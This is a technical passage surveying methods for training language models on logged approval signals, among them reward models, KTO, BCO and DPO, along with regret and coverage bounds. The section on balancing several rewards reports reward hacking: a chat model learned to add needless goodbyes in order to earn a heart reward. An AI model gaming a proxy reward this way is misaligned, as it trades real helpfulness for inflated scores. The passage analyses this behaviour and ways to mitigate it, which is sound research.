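where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is now the KL divergence that the developer allows. Raising $K$ well beyond $\log M$ brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4.

They checked the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For their smallest reward model, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence supports slow growth more strongly than it supports the exact formula. Because the study used comparisons and an artificial judge, real users' verdicts on single responses might follow a different curve. The formula also doesn't account for a signal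 that measures the wrong thing.

### Balancing several rewards

Han and colleagues address reward hacking by balancing the heart reward against other rewards. They tried several weights and favoured 0.1, which kept most of the helpfulness and eliminated the worst behaviour, repeated goodbyes. The word "bye" was still nearly three times as common as in the baseline, and they describe a complete solution as an open problem.

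The balance may have been incomplete partly because each reward had its own set of prompts. Only P[Love] scored responses to the P[Love] prompts, so a needless goodbye there carried no direct penalty for being unhelpful. The helpfulness reward could affect those responses only indirectly, because training on its own prompts changed the same model's parameters. Han and colleagues suggest that future work give the heart reward only to responses with a high helpfulness score. A goodbye would then still earn the reward when the user is leaving, but not in reply to gibberish.

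Extra rewards help only where they detect what the heart reward misses. A more general defence is to limit how far any score can raise a response's probability. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$, so a rare response with an inflated score can dominate the policy's output when $\beta$ is small. Huang and colleagues instead use a chi-squared penalty, which makes the factor grow only linearly with the score. If the settings cap this factor at 100, the flawed response in the example can rise from one in 10,000 to at most one in 100. In their tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-$N$ selection rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while the chi-squared method avoided the decline.

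Other production systems have given predicted user reactions a smaller role or dropped the reward model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat system whose main reward comes from a model of curated preferences. It uses predicted user signals only as an auxiliary reward because they stay noisy even after extensive filtering. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender with plentiful feedback. Training it directly on users' reactions raised watch time by 0.610% and video views by 0.647%, compared with 0.537% and 0.505% for training on a reward model. These differences are small, and the source of the reward may not be their only cause, because cost had limited reward-model training in the previous version of the system to samples for 1% of users.

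## Third view: train on approved and disapproved responses without display probabilities

A developer can also train the language model directly on the logged verdicts. Each example contains a context, the response the user saw and the user's verdict. Training makes approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely. This method doesn't need display probabilities, a second response to the same prompt or a separate reward model.

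For many developers, this is the only option. An old log may lack display probabilities, and the model that produced the responses may be gone. If a support agent wrote the response, it never had a display probability. Direct training also takes little compute, because it needs only one extra model, a frozen reference model, and generates no text during training. It uses only responses that users judged, so it avoids the errors a reward model could make on other responses.

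### The log-ratio as a reward

The two best-known methods derive a reward from the language model itself. They compare its current probability for a response with the probability under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model before this round of training:

$$h(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

This log-ratio is positive if training has made the response more likely. It can stand in for a reward because of the KL penalty from the previous section. With a true reward $r^*$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r^*(x,y)/\beta)$ divided by a number $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

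$$\beta\,h(x,y)=r^*(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x).$$

The scaled log-ratio of the ideal policy is therefore the reward minus an offset that depends only on the context.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on pairs in which someone preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta h(x,y_w)-\beta h(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

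When two responses to the same prompt are compared, the offset cancels. With a verdict on only one response, the offset remains, and the developer has to replace it with some other number.

### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh and colleagues named their method, KTO, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. The loss for one example is

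$$\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(h(x,y)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if the user approved,}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-h(x,y))\big)\big] & \text{if the user disapproved.}\end{cases}$$

The *log-ratio* $h$ is the only part that training changes directly, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss levels off. With $\beta=0.1$ and $z_0=0$, the loss on an approved response starts at half of $\lambda_D$ and falls to a tenth of it when $h$ reaches 22. The response is then 3.6 billion times as likely as it was at the start, but a 500-token response reaches that ratio if each token becomes about 4.5% more likely.

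The *reference point* $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the current model from the reference model, which equals the average log-ratio of the responses the current model would give. An approved response counts as a gain only to the extent that its log-ratio exceeds this average. Sampling new responses to estimate $z_0$ would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, average the log-ratios of these pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. They treat the result as a constant during training.

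The *weights* $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ apply to approved and disapproved examples. For a response with approval rate $v$, the expected loss is

$$\lambda_D v-\big[\lambda_D v-\lambda_U(1-v)\big]\,\sigma\big(\beta(h-z_0)\big).$$

The bracket is positive when $v$ exceeds $\lambda_U/(\lambda_D+\lambda_U)$. KTO therefore makes a response more likely if its approval rate is above that threshold and less likely if it is below. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving approvals a total weight 1 to 1.5 times that of disapprovals. At a ratio of 1, the threshold equals the average approval rate in the log, so the weights act as a baseline.

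In the earlier A/B log, users approved of A 60% of the times it was shown, B 80% of the times, and 62% of responses overall. Balanced weights push A down and B up. With equal weights, the threshold is 50%, so KTO pushes both up. If $\beta=0.1$ and the reference model gives A 90% of the time, as the logging policy did, the loss with equal weights is lowest when the model gives B only about 25% of the time.

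The theory behind KTO's name has little influence on these settings. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, the median person weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, while KTO's default weights are equal. Ethayarajh and colleagues also say that a value function for gambles with money almost certainly doesn't match how people judge text.

### One response per prompt

The 2024 experiments mostly split preference pairs, labelling the preferred response as approved and the other as disapproved. To remove the pairing, Ethayarajh and colleagues also kept just one response per prompt. They trained a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr-β-SFT, on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and measured accuracy on four benchmarks:

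| Training | GSM8K (mathematics) | BBH (reasoning) | HumanEval (code) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond fine-tuning | 39.0 | 46.3 | 30.1 | 57.2 |
| DPO on pairs | 40.0 | 44.1 | 30.1 | 58.2 |
| KTO, both responses | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 | 58.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 30.7 | 58.0 |

KTO kept most of its lead with half the data. The gains are large on two benchmarks and negligible on the others.

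A second test used Mistral-7B and OpenAssistant, a dataset with several responses per prompt. GPT-4 compared each model's outputs with reference answers from the dataset. The win rate was 60.0% for DPO, 65.2% for KTO on all responses, and 63.1% for KTO on one response per prompt. Using one response per prompt left out 72% of the data. The 90% intervals are about ±3.6 points, so the single-response result is as good as DPO's but not clearly better.

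As in Han and colleagues' test with single labels, these labels still came from comparisons, which makes them easier to learn from than thumbs.

### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the language model as a classifier that predicts approval. Their method, BCO, uses the scaled log-ratio, minus a shift $\delta$, as the classifier's logit, meaning the logarithm of the predicted odds of approval:

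$$\hat r(x,y)=\sigma\big(\beta h(x,y)-\delta\big).$$

The loss is the log loss from the previous section, so the language model also serves as the reward model. Jung and colleagues set $\delta$ halfway between the average of $\beta h$ on approved responses and its average on disapproved ones, and smooth $\delta$ over training steps.

BCO and KTO differ most on examples that the model currently gets badly wrong. Suppose a user approved of a response whose logit is −4. BCO gives the example a weight of $\sigma(4)=0.98$ in the gradient, close to the maximum of 1. KTO gives it a weight of $\sigma(4)\,\sigma(-4)=0.018$, so the example barely affects the update. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage because such an example may be mislabelled, though they concede that the model may also fail to learn from hard examples that matter. When they replaced KTO's bounded loss with a logarithmic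 one, accuracy fell by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH.

Jung and colleagues trace KTO's weaknesses to the reference point instead. In their runs, $z_0$ soon fell to zero and stayed there, which held the model close to the reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues had expected this whenever the developer first fine-tunes the model on the approved responses, and they suggest setting $z_0$ to zero in that case.

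Jung and colleagues also connect BCO to DPO. For any pair,

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta h_w-\beta h_l\big)\;<\;-\log\sigma\big(\beta h_w-\delta\big)-\log\sigma\big(\delta-\beta h_l\big),$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the log-ratios of the preferred and the rejected response. To prove it, write $a=\beta h_w-\delta$ and $b=\delta-\beta h_l$. The left side is $\log(1+e^{-a-b})$, and the right side is the logarithm of

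$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b})=1+e^{-a-b}+e^{-a}+e^{-b},$$

which is larger. The gap is smallest when $\delta$ is midway between the two scaled log-ratios. If these are 2 and 1, the DPO loss is 0.31. The right side is 1.44 with no shift and 0.95 with the best one.

The bound requires the same model, reference model and $\beta$ on both sides, one $\delta$ for both responses, and the sum of the two classification losses rather than their average. To be meaningful, it also requires a pair of responses to the same prompt. The inequality holds arithmetically for any two responses, but if their prompts differ, the left side measures a comparison that nobody made, and the context offsets no longer cancel.

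### Why display probabilities can drop out

The log loss explains how a method can ignore display probabilities and still rank responses correctly. Fix a context and a response with approval rate $v(y)$. Its expected contribution to the loss is

$$\mu(y\mid x)\,\Big[-v(y)\log\hat r(y)-\big(1-v(y)\big)\log\big(1-\hat r(y)\big)\Big].$$

The display probability multiplies the whole bracket. It determines how much the response matters to the total, but the bracket is smallest at $\hat r(y)=v(y)$ whatever the multiplier, as long as it isn't zero. A classifier flexible enough to fit every response separately therefore learns every approval rate. In the A/B log it learns these log-odds:

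$$\text{A: }\log\frac{540}{360}=0.41,\qquad \text{B: }\log\frac{80}{20}=1.39.$$

Like a separate reward model, it ranks B first without any weights, whereas the weight-free Offset Tree needed nearly noise-free labels.

Ranking B first is not the same as saying B. With an offset that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the fitted policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{v(y)}{1-v(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

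If the reference model gives A 90% of the time, the new model gives B 23% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 99.95% of the time with $\beta=0.1$.

### When the argument fails

A language model can fit the log-odds only if the offset is right, because its probabilities must add up to 1 and the log-ratios of all responses can't rise together. Suppose the A/B log comes from an older assistant, and the new assistant's reference model gives A and B equal probability. With $\delta=0$ and $\beta=0.1$, the log loss is lowest when the model gives A 72% of the time, even with unlimited data. Both responses have approval rates above one half, so raising the probability of either would reduce its part of the loss, but the model can't raise both. Raising A's probability reduces the total loss more because A makes up 90% of the log.

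BCO's shift corrects this example and restores B to over 99%. However, BCO uses the same shift for all contexts, and a question on which users approve of almost anything needs a different shift from one on which they approve of almost nothing. Richemond and colleagues, whose method also leaves out display probabilities, train a second network to supply a shift for each context.

Limited models bring the display probabilities back too. Suppose half of an assistant's users are beginners and half are experts, and the old assistant showed A mostly to beginners and B mostly to experts:

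| Users | Response | Shown | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | A | 450 | 360 | 80% |
| Beginners | B | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Experts | A | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Experts | B | 450 | 135 | 30% |

B is better for both groups. But a model that can't tell the groups apart learns the pooled approval rates, 74% for A and 36% for B, and ranks A first, because nine in ten of A's verdicts came from beginners, who approve of most things. Dividing each group's approvals by the display probabilities gives A 360/0.9 + 10/0.1 = 500 approvals per thousand users and B 45/0.1 + 135/0.9 = 600, which correctly ranks B first. A more flexible model wouldn't help if the old assistant chose its responses using something missing from the log, such as a stored profile of the user.

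A response that the logging policy never showed has a display probability of zero, so its term in the loss is zero whatever probability the model gives it. That probability then depends on how training on other responses changes the shared parameters. Direct training never scores such a response, so it can't detect when the model starts to produce it.

Training on old approvals can also harm a better model. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that whether a response is desirable depends on the model being trained. If a model usually writes responses worth nine out of ten, raising the probability of approved responses worth eight may make it worse. They estimate that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback. Last year's thumbs-ups can cause the same problem if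 the assistant has improved since.

### Two kinds of bound

Jung and colleagues' BCO inequality relates two training losses, and approval rates appear on neither side. A regret transfer bound, such as the one for Binary Offset, instead relates a classifier's regret to the approval that users would give the resulting policy. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that minimising an upper bound need not minimise the quantity it bounds.

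When verdicts are noisy, the inequality may not guarantee any improvement over the untrained model. In the A/B log, the untrained model, which is identical to the reference, has a BCO loss of $2\log 2=1.386$, the sum of the average loss on approvals and the average loss on disapprovals. The best possible classifier only lowers this to 1.368, because many users disapprove of good responses and approve of weaker ones. The inequality then guarantees a DPO loss below 1.368, but the untrained model's DPO loss is already 0.693.

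The regression bound from the previous section does lead from the classifier to user approval. The regret in log loss is at least twice the regret in squared error, a consequence of Pinsker's inequality. If a policy picks the response with the highest predicted approval, and picks $a$ when $a^*$ is better, users lose at most

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac1{p_a}+\frac1{p_{a^*}}\right)\frac{\mathrm{reg}_{\log}}{2}},$$

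where $\mathrm{reg}_{\log}$ is the log-loss regret on the log. The display probabilities vanish from the perfect classifier but return in the guarantee for an imperfect one. A language model trained with BCO also samples from its whole distribution instead of picking the top prediction, so even this bound doesn't cover it directly.

### Comparisons with paired training

Jung and colleagues (revised 2025) trained on HelpSteer2, in which each prompt has two responses with helpfulness scores. They kept 7,221 prompts whose two scores differed. They used the pairs for DPO and the 14,442 separate responses for KTO and BCO, counting the top score as approval and anything lower as disapproval. The table gives scores on two benchmarks that use an automatic judge.

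| Starting model | Benchmark | Before training | DPO | KTO | BCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 26.86 | 29.50 | 27.81 | 31.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 20.90 | 25.99 | 23.42 | 28.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 47.73 | 47.82 | 47.76 | 50.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 31.43 | 30.95 | 28.25 | 30.54 |

BCO beat DPO in three of the four rows, though their Arena-Hard intervals, about two points either way, overlap. On two datasets of ordinary preference pairs, BCO and DPO performed about equally well, and KTO was usually worse than both.

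BCO and DPO didn't receive the same information. About 39% of the separate responses counted as approved, and no prompt could have two approved responses, so about 23% of the prompts had two disapproved ones. For those prompts, BCO's training data marked both responses as disapproved, while DPO's showed only which was better. Absolute scores may therefore explain part of BCO's lead.

The learning rate may also have put KTO at a disadvantage. Jung and colleagues used $5\times10^{-7}$ for every method, both on the preference pairs and in the runs in the table. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend $5\times10^{-6}$ for KTO, ten times as high, although their own main comparisons also used DPO's default.

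D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared DPO with a version of KTO that takes pairs, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets. KTO did better on two datasets and DPO on the other two, judging by each run's best checkpoint on the June 2024 edition of their main benchmark. On the August edition, DPO did better on three. The results depended more on the data than on which of the two losses was used.

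Similar losses now train other kinds of model. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies KTO to a model that doesn't write text from left to right. The probability of a whole response is hard to compute for such a model, so the method uses a lower bound instead, which may bias the training. *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (2026) compares star ratings of images with a threshold to label them approved or disapproved, then trains with a classification loss like DPO's.

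None of the comparisons with DPO used thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from a deployed assistant. They used UltraFeedback, which supplies pairs of responses, OpenAssistant, which has several responses per prompt, and HelpSteer2, which has two scored responses per prompt. Jung and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the lack of a benchmark with real binary ratings.

### Personalising a model

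Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, tested unpaired losses on a different kind of label. To adapt a model to one person, they counted that person's own past texts as approved and other people's texts as disapproved, without asking anyone to rate them. The tasks included writing headlines, reviews and abstracts in the person's style. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with what the person actually wrote.

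CoPE, the paired method in the comparison, generates a worse alternative to each of the person's texts and trains with DPO. The supervised method trains only on the person's own texts. All the results below are for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

| Task | Supervised | CoPE (paired) | KTO | BCO | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.378 | 0.392 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
| Reviews | 0.319 | 0.335 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
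| Topic writing | 0.278 | 0.281 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.205 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Scholarly titles | 0.510 | 0.519 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

KTO and BCO did worse than supervised training on every task by this measure. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the labels. Another person's headline is usually good, so treating it as disapproved teaches the model to avoid the qualities of a competent headline as well as the other person's style.

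Their own method, C-BPO, corrects for this. It treats other people's texts as a mixture in which a share $\alpha$ would suit the target user and the rest would not. If $\ell$ is the loss for labelling a text as disapproved, its average over the unsuitable texts alone is

$$\frac{\mathbf{E}_{\text{others}}[\ell]-\alpha\,\mathbf{E}_{\text{own}}[\ell]}{1-\alpha}.$$

The person's own texts are used to represent the suitable share, so the developer doesn't have to identify which texts belong to it. C-BPO replaces the loss on disapproved examples with this corrected average, or with zero if the average is negative. It beat CoPE on all five tasks by ROUGE-1 and on four by a related measure, which suggests that the mislabelled examples had limited KTO and BCO more than the lack of pairs had.

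Meta's heart data have a similar flaw, because messages without a heart include many that users liked. The same subtraction could apply there if messages with hearts resemble the other messages users liked. The developer would also need an estimate of $\alpha$, here the share of messages without hearts that users liked. Ma and colleagues estimate their $\alpha$ from how similar people's texts are, but a log of hearts contains no comparable information about the users who left none.

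## Whether the guarantees survive when the possible responses cannot be counted

The Offset Tree turns a binary classifier into a policy for choosing among $k$ answers, with regret at most $k-1$ times the classifier's. If the classifier's regret is 5%, an assistant choosing among four prepared answers has a regret of at most 15%. With 21 or more answers, the limit is 100% or higher, which every policy satisfies.

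Free text is far beyond that point. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens. The bound is still no help if we exclude gibberish, which makes up almost all of these strings. If only five tokens made sense at each position, there would still be about 95 trillion responses, and a log of a billion verdicts could contain at most one in 95,000 of them.

Under all three views, the guarantees weaken as the number of possible responses, $k$, grows. Importance weighting divides by the probability that a response was shown, which is tiny for long text. With 95 trillion possible responses, the regression bound for reward models, $\sqrt{2k\,\mathrm{reg}_{\text{sq}}}$, is below 1 only if the squared-error regret is below about $5\times10^{-15}$. Direct training has no $k$ in its loss, but the guarantee for its classifier contains the inverse of the same probability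 that importance weighting divides by.

The theorems describe worst cases. The rate of heart reactions to Meta's model rose by 28% and Cursor's suggestions improved, although both companies' models write free text. Something about language models or their users must therefore make the problem easier than the theorems assume.

### Choosing one token at a time

A language model picks 20 tokens in turn rather than comparing $10^{94}$ strings, and an Offset Tree could work in a similar way. A balanced binary tree with $10^{94}$ leaves has only about 312 levels, so the policy could reach a complete response in about 312 binary decisions, few enough that computation is not the obstacle.

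The regret bound doesn't improve, however, because the theorem starts from the average regret over all $k-1$ matches. In the proof by Beygelzimer and Langford, the policy loses reward only in matches on the path from the best response's leaf to the root, and there are at most 312 of those. If the classifier had a weighted regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each of them, the policy regret would be at most $312\,\varepsilon$. But a classifier could be right in nearly all the matches in the tree and still be wrong in every match on that path. This would rarely be detectable from the log, because a match near the leaves compares two particular strings, and users have usually seen neither.

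Treating each token as a separate decision gives the same number, because the factor $k-1$ becomes $k^T$ over $T$ steps. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 steps, $k^T$ is $10^{94}$. Beygelzimer and Langford conclude that further progress on multi-step problems requires additional assumptions.

In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020), Sachdeva, Su and Joachims study logs in which some responses had no chance of being shown. They consider three remedies, each of which has a counterpart for language models: restricting the available responses, extrapolating rewards to the unseen ones, and allowing only policies that seldom give unseen responses.

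### Short menus

If the assistant picks from a short list, $k$ is small again and the original theory applies. *Contextual Bandit Applications in a Customer Support Bot* (Sajeev, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system at Microsoft. When a user types a question, a search component retrieves a few prewritten dialogues and support articles. The policy then opens one directly, asks the user to confirm it, offers a choice of two to four, or replies that it didn't understand. Afterwards the bot asks whether the answer solved the problem, and the policy trains on the replies, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1.

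Because the policy chooses at random with known probabilities, Sajeev and colleagues could log those probabilities and use self-normalised weights to screen new policies before users saw them. They then compared the most promising policies on live traffic. One raised the share of survey replies that reported a solved problem by 12.45%, relative to a neural network trained with policy gradients. Escalations to a human agent fell by 1.12%, though this could be due to chance ($p=0.06$).

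A separate policy recommends up to six topics before the user types anything. During several weeks of monitoring, it raised the rate of solved problems by 2.36% and lowered escalations by 4.09%. It draws on about 3,000 candidates, which could form about $7\times10^{20}$ ordered lists of six. The policy avoids comparing whole lists by scoring each topic separately and showing the highest-scoring ones. This works only if a topic's appeal doesn't depend much on what appears beside it.

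The options can also be language models. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, train a router that reads a prompt and chooses which model answers it. The reward combines the quality of the answer with the cost of producing it. On five kinds of task, the router averaged 73.57%, compared with 70.87% for always using the largest model. Across those tasks and three unfamiliar ones, it cost about a seventh as much.

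The cost saving is clearer than the gain in quality. The router scored 43.01% on one set of factual questions, compared with 29.15% for the largest model. On the other four tasks, their averages were almost identical, at 81.2% and 81.3%. Wei and colleagues simulated the feedback by hiding the other models' scores in existing benchmark records, so the rewards were benchmark scores rather than users' judgments.

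A menu lowers the regret because the bound compares the policy with the best item on the list rather than the best possible response. If Microsoft's search finds no relevant article, even a policy with zero regret leaves the user without an answer. Sachdeva and colleagues point out a related drawback of allowing only responses that the logging policy could show. If the best response is not among them, the new policy can never choose it, even if the log contains many similar responses.

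A developer could instead have the language model write four drafts for each prompt and train a policy to pick one. The drafts would be part of the context, and their positions in the list would be the four choices. A binary regret of 5% would again limit the policy regret to 15%, measured against the best of the four drafts. The quality of that best draft depends on the language model.

### Similar responses, similar rewards

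A learner can also get by with few verdicts if a verdict on one response is evidence about others. Microsoft's policy for typed questions uses an explicit form of this assumption:

$$\mathbf{E}[r(y)\mid x]=w^\top\phi(x,y).$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of 2,048 numbers, or features, that a neural network computes from the request and the candidate answer, and $w$ is a list of weights. The learner has to estimate 2,048 weights, no matter how many candidates there are.

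The same features indicate how much evidence the log contains about a response that nobody has seen. Let $B$ be the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over all log entries. The effective number of trials for a response is

$$n(x,y)=\frac{1}{\phi(x,y)^\top B^{-1}\phi(x,y)}.$$

If every response has a feature of its own, its effective count is the number of times users saw it. Suppose instead that there are only two features, and the log contains ten responses with features (1, 0) and ten with (0, 1). A new response with features (0.6, 0.8) has an effective count of 1/(0.036 + 0.064) = 10, even though no user has seen it. A response with a third feature that appears nowhere in the log would have an effective count near zero. The policy explores responses with low effective counts more often.

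How well the linear assumption holds depends on the features. "Boil it for six minutes" and "boil it for sixty minutes" differ by one word, but users would approve of only one. A neural network can learn to separate the two if its training data contain that kind of difference. Sajeev and colleagues acknowledge that the linear assumption is hard to check with so many features. Meta's reward model made the same kind of mistake when it learned that unprompted goodbyes resemble the end of a pleasant conversation.

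Realizability, the condition behind SquareCB, is weaker than this, and SquareCB's guarantee still depends on the number of choices $K$. To remove $K$, the responses must be related closely enough that trying one also tests many others. Reward models and direct training both rely on such relationships, since each verdict changes parameters that affect every response. Neither method has a theorem establishing how far the relationships extend for real text.

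### Coverage in place of a count

The third remedy is to aim only for policies that the log covers. The coverage value $C^\pi$, introduced with the second view, is how many times more likely a policy $\pi$ is than the reference model to give a response, averaged over the responses $\pi$ gives.

Suppose a share $q$ of the reference model's responses to a prompt are good. A policy that gives only those responses, in the same proportions as before, raises the probability of each by a factor of $1/q$, so its coverage value is $1/q$. If one response in five is good, the value is 5, even if there are trillions of good responses, each with a probability close to zero. In the least favourable case, the reference model picks uniformly among $k$ responses and only one is good, so the coverage value is again the number of responses, $k$.

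Huang and colleagues prove that their chi-squared method achieves the best reward possible under such a limit, up to constant factors. A simplified version of the result is easy to state. Fix a prompt, and let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error of a reward model on the reference model's own responses. Among all policies with a coverage value of at most $C$, let $\hat\pi$ be the one with the highest predicted reward. Then for every other policy $\pi$ in that group, the true values for this prompt satisfy

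$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The proof uses the inequality from the second view twice. For any policy in the group, the predicted value differs from the true value by at most $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. Since $\hat\pi$ has the highest predicted value, its true value can be lower than that of $\pi$ by at most the sum of the errors on the two policies, which is at most $2\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. Huang and colleagues' lower bound of $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ shows that no method using the same reward model could improve this guarantee by more than a factor of eight.

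This bound does not include the number of possible responses. If the reward model's typical error is 5 percentage points and one response in five to a prompt is good, the loss is at most $2\sqrt{5\times0.0025}\approx0.22$. This limit reaches 1 when $C$ is 100. With that reward model, the theorem can therefore support improvement towards answers that the starting model gives more than one time in a hundred, but it guarantees nothing about rarer ones.

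For the guarantee to hold, the reward model must be accurate on responses from the reference model, so verdicts on an older assistant may not be enough. The developer must also limit how far the policy moves, and an ordinary KL penalty doesn't enforce this particular limit. Most importantly, the theorem takes $\varepsilon$ as given. To make it small with one verdict per context, the learner still has to generalise across similar contexts and responses.

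Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, remove the reward model's error from the problem by supposing that someone can check every response, as with a mathematical answer. The assistant draws about $N$ responses and returns a correct one if there is any. Compared with a policy $\pi$, its shortfall is then of the same order as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

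If $\pi$ gives only the reference model's correct responses, in their original proportions, this measure of coverage is the share of prompts on which the reference model is right at most once in $N$ attempts on average. Drawing $N$ responses works if and only if there is coverage of this kind.

They also tested the effect of response length by training models on a graph-reasoning problem at three lengths. After training, the KL divergence between the data and the model grew in proportion to length, but $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ did not depend on length. Longer answers have far more alternatives, but a model need not cover the good ones any worse. This evidence comes from one artificial task, where correctness is easy to define.

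However, Chen and colleagues note that developers generally cannot estimate the coverage $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, because it depends on the unknown distribution of the data. Logs with one verdict per prompt add another difficulty, because they may not show whether failures are spread evenly across prompts or concentrated on some of them. Suppose users approve of half of an assistant's responses. The assistant might have an even chance of pleasing the user on every prompt, or it might always succeed on half the prompts and always fail on the rest. If no prompt resembles another, the logs look the same in both cases. But in the first case, four drafts include at least one good response 94% of the time, while in the second, extra drafts don't help. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs verdicts on several responses to the same prompt.

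### When the system always shows its top response

Many services show only the response their model rates highest. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, explain that commercial translation systems do this to avoid the risk of showing a worse translation. The display probability is then 1 for the top response and 0 for all others.

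Importance weighting corrects for how often each response appeared, and it has nothing to correct when a response never appeared. Sachdeva and colleagues show that the bias of the estimate is the reward that the new policy would earn from responses with a display probability of zero:

$$\text{bias}=-\,\mathbf{E}_x\Big[\sum_{y:\,\mu(y\mid x)=0}\pi(y\mid x)\,v(x,y)\Big],$$

where $v(x,y)$ is the response's true average reward. Take the egg question again, but let the old assistant always answer "it depends", which half of users approve. The candidate model from the first view says "six minutes" half the time, "twelve minutes" a tenth of the time and "it depends" otherwise. Its true value is 0.67. The estimate is only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, because the 0.47 that it would earn from the other two answers is missing. More data wouldn't change this.

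The way verdicts are coded now determines what the model learns. If approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0, the estimate is highest for a model that always says "it depends". If approval counts as 0 and disapproval as −1, the estimate is highest for a model that never says "it depends", and it is the same whether the model says "six minutes" or "twelve minutes" instead.

Dividing by the sum of the weights removes this dependence, but in the example it gives 0.20/0.4 = 0.5, the approval rate of "it depends" alone. This amounts to assuming that unseen responses are as good as seen ones. The average weight is still useful as a measure of how much the candidate overlaps with the log. Here it is 0.4, so 60% of the candidate's responses lie outside the log. Sachdeva and colleagues use the average weight to keep a new policy close to the logged responses, and they found this restriction particularly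 effective.

#### Learning from translation logs

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler began with the simplest objective for such a log, which sets every display probability to 1:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,\pi(y_i\mid x_i).$$

Lawrence and colleagues proved that the objective has the same useless solution as the importance-weighted estimate. Here, that solution is to copy the old system, including its mistakes. For two logged translations with rewards of 0.9 and 0.2, the objective is highest, at 0.55, when the model repeats both.

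They add two corrections, known as control variates because statisticians use them to reduce the variance of estimates. The first divides by the sum of the model's probabilities for the logged translations. If these are $a$ and $b$ in the example, the objective becomes

$$\frac{0.9\,a+0.2\,b}{a+b}.$$

Repeating the poor translation now lowers the result. But self-normalised weights still have the same weakness, because the objective reaches its maximum of 0.9 whenever $b=0$ and $a>0$, even if $a$ is one in a million.

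The second correction uses a reward predictor to close that gap, as the doubly robust estimate does. A further version multiplies the predictions by a constant chosen to reduce the variance.

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler tested these methods in the TED experiment from the first view, which used simulated rewards, and in a similar experiment on French news. The table shows the improvement in BLEU over the original system. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations. The last column is for a system tuned on the correct translations.

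| Text | Logged translations | Dividing by the sum | With reward predictor | With scaled predictor | Tuned on correct translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks | Always the top one | +0.67 | +1.41 | +2.02 | +2.82 |
| TED talks | Random samples | +0.58 | +2.04 | +2.09 | +2.82 |
| News | Always the top one | +0.94 | +1.05 | +1.13 | +2.81 |

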